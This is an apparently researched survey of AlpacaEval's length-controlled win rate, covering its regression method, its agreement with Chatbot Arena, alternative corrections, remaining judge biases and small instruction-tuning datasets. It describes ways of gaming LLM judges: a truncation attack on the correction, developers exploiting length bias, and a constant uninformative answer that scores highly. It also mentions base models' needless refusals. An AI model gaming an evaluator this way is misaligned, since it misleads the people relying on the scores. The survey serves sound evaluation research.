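Shen's counts allow a rough estimate of how much extra detail raised the 67% win rate. If the sample is typical, about 12 of the 151 wins were mistakes, and in about 100 both answers did what the user asked. Turning the 12 mistakes into losses lowers the win rate to 62%. Also counting the 100 as ties lowers it to about 42%, which would put the full-Alpaca model ahead. The 42% is probably too low, because Shen didn't examine the 65 losses, and GPT-4 may have decided some of those on detail too. The 20-point difference between the two estimates depends entirely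 on whether extra detail should count in favor of an answer that already does what the user asked.

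## Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval

Shen's two estimates of the same win rate differ by 20 points because only one counts extra detail in a model's favor. AlpacaEval's designers had the same problem on a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, where nobody could read every answer and decide whether the detail was useful. Dubois and colleagues responded with the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how a model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It is calculated from the judge's existing verdicts, so it needs no new answers or judging.

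AlpacaEval now uses the corrected figure by default. Researchers still report it, for example in *SP^2DPO* (2026), a study of preference training.

### From verdicts to a corrected score

The method treats length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of model affects the verdict. It predicts the verdict with the length difference fixed at zero, which gives what statisticians call a controlled direct effect.

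For each prompt, a logistic regression predicts the probability q that the judge prefers the tested model's answer:

q = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The three terms stand for the model, the length of its answer and the difficulty of the instruction.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, b | The tested model and the baseline |
| x | The instruction |
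| z_m, z_b | The two models' answers to x |
| logistic(t) | 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%) |
| θ_m − θ_b | The model term: how much better or worse m is than b, apart from length and difficulty |
| len(z_m) − len(z_b) | How much longer m's answer is |
| s | The standard deviation of that difference |
| φ | The length coefficient: how strongly the verdicts on m depend on length |
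| γ_x | How difficult the instruction is for the baseline |
| ψ_m − ψ_b | How strongly m's results against b depend on that difficulty |

The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1. The feature is 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two longer. Doubling the difference adds little, which reflects the researchers' view that extra length should have strongly diminishing returns.

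To estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions, Dubois and colleagues fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. They keep those difficulty values and fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

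length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

We can read a length-controlled win rate like an ordinary win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 35% against another, the second scores 65% against the first.

In an invented example, the model term is −0.6, the length coefficient is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, which nearly cancels the model term, so the predicted win rate is about 50%. Removing the length term leaves −0.6 and lowers the win rate to about 35%. If the answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the uncorrected win rate would be about 23%, and the corrected rate would still be 35%. The correction thus lowers the scores of models that write long answers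 and raises those of models that write short ones.

The length coefficient comes from differences among the model's own answers. Most models write more than the baseline on some prompts and less on others. The coefficient is positive if, after adjusting for prompt difficulty, the judge prefers the model more often on the prompts where it wrote more.

### Prompts for brevity and detail

If the correction works, asking a model to write more or less should change its score only slightly. Dubois and colleagues tested this on six models, each with a prompt to give as much detail as possible, an ordinary prompt and a prompt to be concise. The table shows the win rates in that order.

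| Model | Uncorrected (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23.2 / 15.8 / 9.4 | 33.8 / 30.2 / 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 / 9.2 / 7.4 | 22.0 / 19.3 / 15.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.9 / 2.6 / 2.0 | 6.8 / 5.9 / 4.5 |

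The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose scores spanned 10 points instead of 41, and almost perfectly for Mixtral. Across the models, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from about 25% of their average to 10%, partly because the averages rose. Claude 2.1's scores still spanned 12 points, down from 15. Relative to their average, Alpaca-7B's scores varied as much as they had without the correction.

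Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate. A concise answer can leave out something the user needed, and a correction for length shouldn't hide that.

The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The biggest falls were among open models trained on preferences, which often wrote longer answers than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

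### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

A score that is hard to manipulate could still measure quality poorly, so Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Among 38 models on both, the rank correlation was 0.94 without the length correction and 0.98 with it, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

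The agreement is weaker among leading models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, found a correlation of 0.908 for 20 top models, slightly below MT-Bench's 0.913. This is partly expected, because models of similar quality are harder to rank than a mixture of strong and weak ones. Li and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which credits a benchmark only for pairs of models that it can separate with confidence. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 81.2% on this measure and MT-Bench scored 26.1%. Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark they were introducing, scored highest at 89.1%.

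Chatbot Arena also ranks models by voters' preferences. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may respond more to surface features than to facts that are hard to check. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, later adjusted its ranking for length and formatting. The correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the corrected scores agree with these voters but doesn't rule out style bias.

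Still, removing the effect of length made the two rankings more alike. If the voters had favored long answers as strongly as GPT-4 Turbo did, the adjustment would probably have made the rankings less alike. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had been giving length too much weight even by the voters' standards.

### The truncation test

Any published correction gives developers something new to exploit. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack on their own correction. They cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about as long. The resulting set deserved a very low score, and its uncorrected win rate was 3.7%.

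A simple version of the correction raised the score to 25.9%. Nearly all the short answers had lost and the answers of normal length had won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate if every answer were as long as the baseline's.

The researchers responded by adding regularization, a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly support a large one. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first and to length only afterwards. The truncated set's score fell to 12.2%, and the researchers report no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

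The attack still more than tripled the uncorrected score. But the three GPT-4 versions in the published leaderboard extract scored between 30.2% and 38.1% with their full answers, so a developer who had those answers would have scored worse by truncating them.

### Other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for prompts where it wrote less. If a model wins 60% of the 700 prompts where it wrote more and 40% of the 105 where it wrote less, its ordinary win rate is 57% and its balanced win rate is 50%. The length-normalized win rate is the ordinary win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length.

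| Metric | Variation with length prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

Truncating answers raised the score on the balanced metric by 40.8 points. The metric gives longer and shorter answers half the score each, however few prompts are in each group, so a handful of good long answers can outweigh hundreds of useless short ones. Normalization resisted truncation better than the regression did, but Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it was slightly better on the other measures and its scores still behave like win rates. The differences in correlation are too small to justify choosing one method over another.

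Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct reward models without assuming a tanh curve. They treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(|x|)

Here r(x) is the reward model's score for an answer, r*(x) is the score it should have received and b(|x|) is the bonus for an answer of length |x|. The method estimates the bonus by fitting a smooth curve through the scores of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. However, the method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers in the collection really are better on average, the curve includes that advantage and the correction removes it.

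Researchers can also control length before the judge sees the answers. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which studies judges that compare summaries, kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for 100-word summaries. This is clean, but it requires a task with a natural target length.

Many AlpacaEval prompts don't indicate how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. The researchers therefore add a word limit to each prompt. They set the limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models and use that answer as the baseline. A model that exceeds the limit loses automatically.

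The resulting win rate reflects both answer quality and compliance with the length limit. GPT-4 Turbo won 29.9% of these comparisons, while Llama 3 70B won 38.5%. But GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 46.1% of prompts, compared with 10.2% for Llama. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 55% and Llama about 43%, which reverses their order.

### Whether length control discards useful information

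Removing the effect of length is fair only if the judge prefers longer answers because of length itself. Hu and colleagues argue that the preference comes mostly from information mass, their term for the amount of information in an answer, which tends to be higher in longer answers. If they are right, setting the length difference to zero removes some of the credit for information along with any bias.

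The AdapAlpaca benchmark compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo writes five baseline answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares a tested model's answer with the baseline answer from the same range.

To evaluate both methods, Hu and colleagues recruited 25 people who worked professionally with language models. They tested three models with three prompts each. The "enhanced" prompt asked for a detailed answer that was also relevant and logical. The table gives win rates against the usual AlpacaEval baseline, except in the third column, where people compared answers of matched length.

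| Model and prompt | People | People, matched length | GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% | 70.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% | 50.8% | 38.6% |
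| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5% | 51.6% | 56.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% | 42.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 40.6% |

On matched answers, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were always within about 1.2 points of people's. On the usual comparison, the length-controlled scores were often far from people's verdicts, for example 35.2% against 10.8% in the first row. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

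That comparison isn't quite fair, because people judged the answers with their length included, while the length-controlled score is supposed to leave length out. People's verdicts on matched answers are a better target. The length-controlled score was closer to those verdicts than the uncorrected one in six of the nine rows, and it was within four points of them for all three sets of detailed answers.

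The regression did badly on the concise answers from Llama and Qwen, scoring them 18 and 22 points higher than people did. AdapAlpaca compares the model's short answer with another short answer, while the regression predicts how the model would do if it wrote as much as the usual baseline, about 360 words. A model can be poor at short answers and good at longer ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports a length-controlled score of 34.4% for Llama 3 70B's ordinary answers, so the regression's 25.7% is a better guide to the model's usual performance than 7.2%, but a poor guide to the quality of its concise answers.

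The enhanced answers are the best evidence that the length correction can hide a real improvement. People preferred GPT-4 Turbo's enhanced answers 58.9% of the time even when the competing answer was of similar length, but the length-controlled score was 49.4%, which implies no improvement. Llama's length-controlled score was nine points too low compared with human preferences between answers of similar length.

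AdapAlpaca also has weaknesses. It treats a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer as matched in length because both fall in the same range. The baseline answers might also be worse than usual because GPT-4 Turbo had to write them to a set length, though this seems to make little difference at ordinary lengths. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to write 200 to 400 words, its answers had a 47.3% win rate against its unrestricted answers, which were about as long.

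People in this study disliked short answers. They rated them lower than GPT-4 Turbo did in all three concise rows, so the preference for length can't come entirely from the model judge. But people may also overvalue length, as AlpacaEval's maintainers suspected their crowd workers did.

Hu and colleagues measured how much of the TÜLU 2 models' gain from direct preference optimization (DPO) was due to length. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and here it also made the models' answers longer. Matching answers for length reduced the gain in win rate from 4.7 points to 3.2 for the 7B model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13B model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70B model, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained.

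More information doesn't always make an answer better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. The models were right more than 65% of the time on data where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. With that share raised to half, their accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. Rewarding information mass would also have favored the misleading answers.

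A more selective correction would remove only the part of the judge's preference for length that people don't share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on model ratings of language learners' requests, demonstrates this with simulated data. Length correlated at 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with model scores. The tutorial regresses the difference between the two scores on length and finds that the model adds 0.23 points per standard deviation of length beyond what people add. This correction keeps the credit that human raters give to longer answers, but it requires human ratings and leaves the raters' biases in place.

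### Models that never write at the baseline's length

A model's length coefficient is less reliable when the model's answers vary little in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate depends on the statistical condition of positivity, which here means that the data must include both long and short answers from the model. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

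If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the length term would be the same on every prompt, and the regression could not separate it from the model term. A model term of −0.6 and a length term of 0.6 predict a 50% win rate, and so do two terms of zero. But the corrected score would be 35% in the first case and 50% in the second, and no judgments of the existing answers could show which is correct. Real length differences vary more, but if a model's answers are nearly always longer, the corrected score depends heavily on the assumed tanh curve and the regularization.

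The same paper gives a possible example. A version of Llama 3 8B tuned on a stronger model's answers wrote about 1,900 characters more than the original. The tuned model's length-controlled score looked too high next to its result on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers. The researchers suggest asking such a model for shorter answers and judging those too.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4 Turbo's answers in each of their five length ranges:

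| Average words | Uncorrected | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Up to 708 words, the correction worked, reducing the range of scores from 50 points to about 10. From 708 to 913 words, however, the uncorrected score fell by 4 points and the corrected score by 18. The longest answers may have been somewhat worse, but the 18-point drop looks more like a failure of the regression, which had to predict results for 360-word answers from a set averaging 913 words.

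Many small tuned models have the opposite problem, because their answers are short. The models that Zhao and colleagues tuned on the full Alpaca data averaged less than 600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for the baseline. The correction estimates how such a model would do if it wrote more than three times as much, and it raised Alpaca-7B's score from 2.6% to 5.9%. That may overstate the model's ability, because a weak model that wrote so much might repeat itself or invent details. The size of any error is hard to know without making the model write longer answers.

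A developer can still look for the length that scores best. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The lowest score is about the same as the original Llama's, and the highest is close to that of Mistral Medium, a stronger model.

### Biases that the correction leaves in place

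AlpacaEval's maintainers state that they control only for length. When only one of two answers contained a list, their original GPT-4 judge chose that answer 69% of the time, about as often as it chose the longer answer. If a tuning set teaches a model to use more lists or a more confident tone without writing more, the length-controlled win rate can still rise. This could explain some of the gain Zhao and colleagues got by rewriting their training answers, which increased the win rate without making the 7B model's answers longer.

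Win rates also depend on the judge. With length controlled, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The order of the five models in that test was the same under all three judges. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that fixing one bias at a time can't remove the differences between judges, and recommends estimating several biases in one statistical model.

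Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can score highly on the length-controlled metric by giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers are useful, although ordinary tuned models are not built to fool the judge.

Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could control for other biases if it included them as features. A term for lists would work like the term for length, and it would be just as hard to tell how much of the preference for lists is legitimate.

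## Small tuning sets scored with length controlled

Several small-data models have both an uncorrected and a length-controlled win rate, so we can check how much of their success came from long answers. The amount varies widely between training sets.

### Early models on the leaderboard

Guanaco, a family of LLaMA models tuned in 2023 on a small set of human conversations, was an early success for small-data tuning. The documentation for Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval* software lists the 65B version at 71.8% on the first version of AlpacaEval. The smaller Guanaco models did poorly on the second version, and controlling for length lowered their ranks. On the March 2024 leaderboard published by Dubois and colleagues, Guanaco-13B fell from 3.5% to 3.0% and dropped 12 places, while Guanaco-7B stayed at 2.9% but dropped 7 places. Alpaca-7B, which was trained on 52,000 examples and gives short answers,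 rose from 2.6% to 5.9%.

Guanaco-13B lost half a point, equivalent to about four of the 805 prompts. It dropped 12 places mainly because models with shorter answers gained points. Its answers averaged 1,774 characters, fewer than the baseline's 2,049, so a correction based only on average length would have raised its score. Presumably, most of its few wins came on prompts where it wrote more than usual.

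Even differences this close to zero can matter. A rough calculation from the odds behind the uncorrected scores suggests that Guanaco-13B would beat Alpaca-7B about 58% of the time, but the same calculation with length-controlled scores gives about 33%. Guanaco-13B, which had the smaller tuning set, thus goes from winning to clearly losing despite its larger base model, although Alpaca's corrected score may be too high.

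Judge scores could also fail to reflect differences in knowledge within the Guanaco family. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reports that Guanaco-65B scored slightly lower than Guanaco-33B on MT-Bench (6.41 versus 6.53) but higher on MMLU (62.1 versus 57.6).

LIMA has no entry in the published leaderboard extracts. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, reproduces 41 entries from July 2024, and none is a model tuned on LIMA or a similar set of a thousand examples. Zhao and colleagues tested LIMA models on AlpacaEval 2.0 but reported only win rates that were not corrected for length. *TACOS* also reports only uncorrected win rates, including 8.12% for Llama 2 7B tuned on a thousand selected and rewritten examples. The official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024, so later studies have had to run the benchmark themselves.

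### Four thousand synthetic examples

The highest length-controlled scores for small-data tuning in this period came from Instruct-SkillMix. Kaur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo list topics that people raise with assistants, the skills needed for each topic, and common types of question. For each training example, they picked two skills and a question type at random and had GPT-4 Turbo write a question that needed both skills, along with an answer. One pair, critical thinking and literature, produced a request from a high-school teacher planning a unit on American literature. With 500 skills there are about 125,000 possible pairs, which keeps the examples varied. The 4,000 examples cost less than $600 in total.

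Llama 3 8B tuned on those 4,000 examples scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 without length control and 42.8% with it, so length explains little of this result. The length-controlled scores were 40.5% for Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, and 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own tuned version.

The same model ranked lower on WildBench, which covers a wider range of tasks. WildBench's judge rates how much better or worse an answer is than a reference answer, with 0 meaning parity. The tuned Llama scored −36.9, ahead of Meta's version at −46.3 but well behind Claude 3 Opus at −21.2. The researchers used WildBench without a length penalty, so harsher treatment of long answers can't explain the lower ranking.

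The tuned Llama scored 7.09 on MT-Bench, and Mistral 7B tuned on the same 4,000 examples scored 7.16. Mistral's own instruct model scored higher, at 7.60, even though its length-controlled win rate was less than half that of the tuned Mistral (17.1% against 36.7%). Kaur and colleagues warn that "our results look stronger on paper than they actually are".

Their training procedure may have favored models that score well on AlpacaEval. They saved a copy of the model after each pass through the data and kept the one with the best length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on 100 held-out questions, using the same judge as AlpacaEval. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it makes a high AlpacaEval score less independent evidence of quality.

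### Adding low-effort answers

Kaur and colleagues also tested the effect of poor training answers, like those crowd workers might write if they put in little effort. They tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples and replaced 20% of the answers, first with single paragraphs and then with long answers that were deliberately sloppy and unhelpful.

The single paragraphs reduced the average length of the model's own answers from 2,936 to 2,336 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 36.2% to 31.6%. But its MT-Bench score rose from 7.20 to 7.32, and its WildBench score barely changed. Some of the drop in win rate may therefore have occurred because the length correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length, rather than because the answers got worse.

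Adding the short answers did more harm to an earlier version of the dataset, whose skills were extracted mostly from Alpaca examples. It lowered the win rate from 31.6% to 23.9% and also lowered the MT-Bench and WildBench scores.

With the sloppy answers, the win rate fell to 24.6% for the main dataset and to 0.8% for the earlier one, so the judge was not rewarding models just for having trained on long answers. The drop to 0.8% is hard to explain, since four-fifths of the training answers were unchanged. It may partly reflect an unstable training run, although the model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 7.04 to 5.01.

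### GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and judge

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the Instruct-SkillMix answers and is also AlpacaEval's baseline and judge. A model that learned GPT-4 Turbo's layout and tone could score higher for the resemblance, even with length controlled. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* cautions that GPT-4 and Claude may favor models tuned on their outputs. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) reports that the benchmark's developers have said this concern also applies to length-controlled win rates.

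Kaur and colleagues' experiments with different teachers (the models that write the training answers) help to assess this. All the models in the table are Mistral 7B tuned on 1,000 examples.

| Training questions | Teacher | Uncorrected | Length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, longest answers | GPT-4, March 2023 | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.83 |
| Alpaca, longest answers | GPT-4 Turbo | 35.2% | 19.6% | 6.99 |
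| Alpaca, longest answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 19.1% | 7.13 |
| Alpaca, random | GPT-4 Turbo | 20.9% | 23.5% | 6.93 |
| SkillMix, earlier version | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.3% | 15.0% | 7.10 |
| SkillMix, earlier version | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.9% | 27.5% | 6.92 |
| SkillMix | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.5% | 38.3% | 7.33 |
| SkillMix | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.7% | 25.5% | 6.88 |

Controlling for length reversed the ranking of two tuned models. Without length control, a model tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the questions with the longest Alpaca answers scored 14 points higher than a model tuned on random Alpaca questions. With length control, it scored four points lower. A developer who looked only at uncorrected win rates would have chosen the wrong set of a thousand questions.

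Replacing the older GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo nearly doubled the length-controlled score on both sets of questions where the researchers tried it, but MT-Bench scores hardly changed. MT-Bench's judge was an older GPT-4, so the difference could reflect a preference specific to GPT-4 Turbo. Or GPT-4 Turbo may have written better answers, and MT-Bench, with only 80 questions, may have been too coarse to detect the improvement.

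The results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't settle whether the judge favors its own style. As the teacher for SkillMix, Claude produced a length-controlled score 13 points below GPT-4 Turbo's, as we might expect from such a bias. But the two teachers were nearly tied on Alpaca's questions. In SkillMix the teacher writes the questions as well as the answers, and Kaur and colleagues found Claude's examples slightly less illustrative, so better questions may explain part of GPT-4 Turbo's advantage.

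Kaur and colleagues also used Claude 3 Opus as the judge. It gave the Mistral model tuned on 4,000 examples of the earlier dataset a length-controlled score of 44.2%, compared with 29.8% from the usual judge. They conclude that a shared model family doesn't explain their results. This is good evidence against a bias found only in GPT-4, but Claude could be biased toward the same headings, lists and confident tone. They didn't compare the answers with their formatting removed.

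Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility with other models in *Preference Leakage*. They tuned copies of Mistral 7B on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B gave to the same 30,000 prompts, then had those three models judge the tuned copies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o and Gemini favored the copies tuned on their own answers, with a bias score of 18.4%. If the two copies were equally good, that score would mean each judge gave its own copy a win rate of about 59%. The pairing of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias, with a score of 1.4%.

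They then had another model rewrite the answers while keeping the content. The bias between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after the rewrite removed style and to 9.8% after it removed formatting. Between Llama and Gemini it fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% in both cases. These training sets were much larger than Instruct-SkillMix, but the results make it likely that some of Instruct-SkillMix's length-controlled score came from style, though we can't tell from them how much.

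### Answers without questions

High scores from so little data raise the question of how much the content of the examples matters. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared deliberately deficient kinds of tuning with ordinary tuning on LIMA, using the same base model for both. It reported length-controlled win rates against the LIMA-tuned model. The untuned Llama 2 7B scored 2.4%.

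In their first experiment, they deleted LIMA's questions and tuned the model on the answers alone. It scored 43.3% against the model tuned on both questions and answers, and a second base model, OLMo 7B, scored 43.7%. The base models could apparently already match answers to questions. Given an instruction, untuned Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer for some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning on LIMA. But the untuned model assigned even higher probabilities to text that wasn't an answer.

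Next they tuned Llama 2 models, each on a single kind of task. Tuning on a thousand math problems gave a score of 23.7%, 571 poems gave 22.9%, 374 Python exercises gave 16.9% and a thousand recipes gave 14.6%. Only the model tuned on chess games failed, scoring 2.1%, because it answered almost everything with chess moves. The other models mostly gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, though the math-tuned model often added four hash marks and a number at the end, as in its training data.

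These wins don't show that the answers were accurate. Asked how US states got their names, the math-tuned model wrote that Georgia was named after "the King of Georgia" and Kentucky after a Colonel James Kent.

Finally, Hewitt and colleagues left the base model's weights alone and changed its output probabilities with three handwritten rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and a score of +4 multiplies the token's weight by e⁴, or about 55. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. Another penalizes tokens already used in the answer. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens, for example by making "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often began needless refusals with them.

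With all three rules, the model scored 24.4%, slightly more than the best single-task model. Removing the rule about ending cut this to 10.4%, removing the repetition rule cut it to 14.3%, and removing the token changes cut it to 16.3%. The rules contain no facts about any question, so the model scored higher because it behaved more like an assistant, which includes stopping in time and not repeating itself. This behavior matters because a base model that rambles is hard to use. But the 22-point gain shows that a higher win rate need not mean more knowledge.

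The opponent was also weak. Zhao and colleagues' LIMA model, built on the same base, had won only 2.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. If we combine the odds again, the answers-only model would score roughly 2% on the usual leaderboard and the three-rule model roughly 1%. Both are far below the Instruct-SkillMix model's 42.8%. That result needs a further explanation, such as the stronger base model, the teacher's style or the content of the training answers.

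*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that decoding settings alone can make a base model look much more capable. Untuned Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on MT-Bench's opening questions when it always chose the most likely next token, with a penalty for repetition. Adding three sample questions and answers to the prompt raised the score to 6.99. The form of the examples evidently mattered even when their content was wrong. Replacing the sample answers with mismatched ones from the same kind of task lowered the score only to 6.24, while using answers to different kinds of task lowered it to 4.13.

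### Selected subsets in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies usually select a small part of a large dataset and compare models tuned on it with models tuned on the whole. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) reports that models tuned on a selected 5% of a dataset can beat models tuned on all of it by up to 5.48 points on average across eight benchmarks. That average combines preference scores such as AlpacaEval's with tests such as GSM8K, so it can't show whether the gain comes from better presentation or better accuracy.

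Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, put each candidate example in a prompt and measured whether it helped the model predict the answers to related questions. They kept the best 10% of two datasets, Alpaca with GPT-4's answers and WizardLM. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini without a length correction, the models tuned on these subsets beat the full-data models, with win rates equivalent to 58% to 65%.

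With length control, the advantage was much less consistent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Alpaca subset scored 14.4% against 13.2% for the full set, but the WizardLM subset scored 13.1% against 14.8%. Subsets chosen by four other methods also scored below the full WizardLM set. These gaps are small. The correction also roughly doubled the scores, which suggests that the answers were short and the estimates less reliable than usual.

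The table of main results leaves out Han and Huang's Mistral models tuned on Alpaca because the full-data model has exactly the same two win rates as the corresponding Llama model, probably through a copying error. GSM8K and MMLU scores are best compared within a study because testing methods differ between studies. The opponent was usually GPT-4 Turbo, but Hewitt and colleagues used a model tuned on LIMA.

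| Base model and tuning | Opponent | Uncorrected (%) | Length-controlled (%) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.9 | 2.9 | – | – |
| Guanaco-13B | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.5 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Alpaca-7B (52,000) | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6 | 5.9 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, LIMA (1,000) | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.7 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, SkillMix (4,000) | GPT-4 Turbo | 44.6 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
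| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | 22.6 | 22.9 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
| Mistral 7B, SkillMix (4,000) | GPT-4 Turbo | 40.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 | 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | 14.7 | 17.1 | 43.7 | 58.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SkillMix (4,000) | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 40.1 | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | 21.5 | 37.2 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full Alpaca | GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7 | 13.2 | 47.5 | 61.8 |
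| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of Alpaca | GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full WizardLM | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0 | 14.8 | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of WizardLM | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.1 | 13.1 | 52.8 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B, full WizardLM | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.6 | 10.8 | 32.4 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B, 10% of WizardLM | GPT-4 Turbo | 5.9 | 11.4 | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, no tuning | LIMA model | – | 2.4 | – | – |
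| Llama 2 7B, LIMA answers only | LIMA model | – | 43.3 | – | – |
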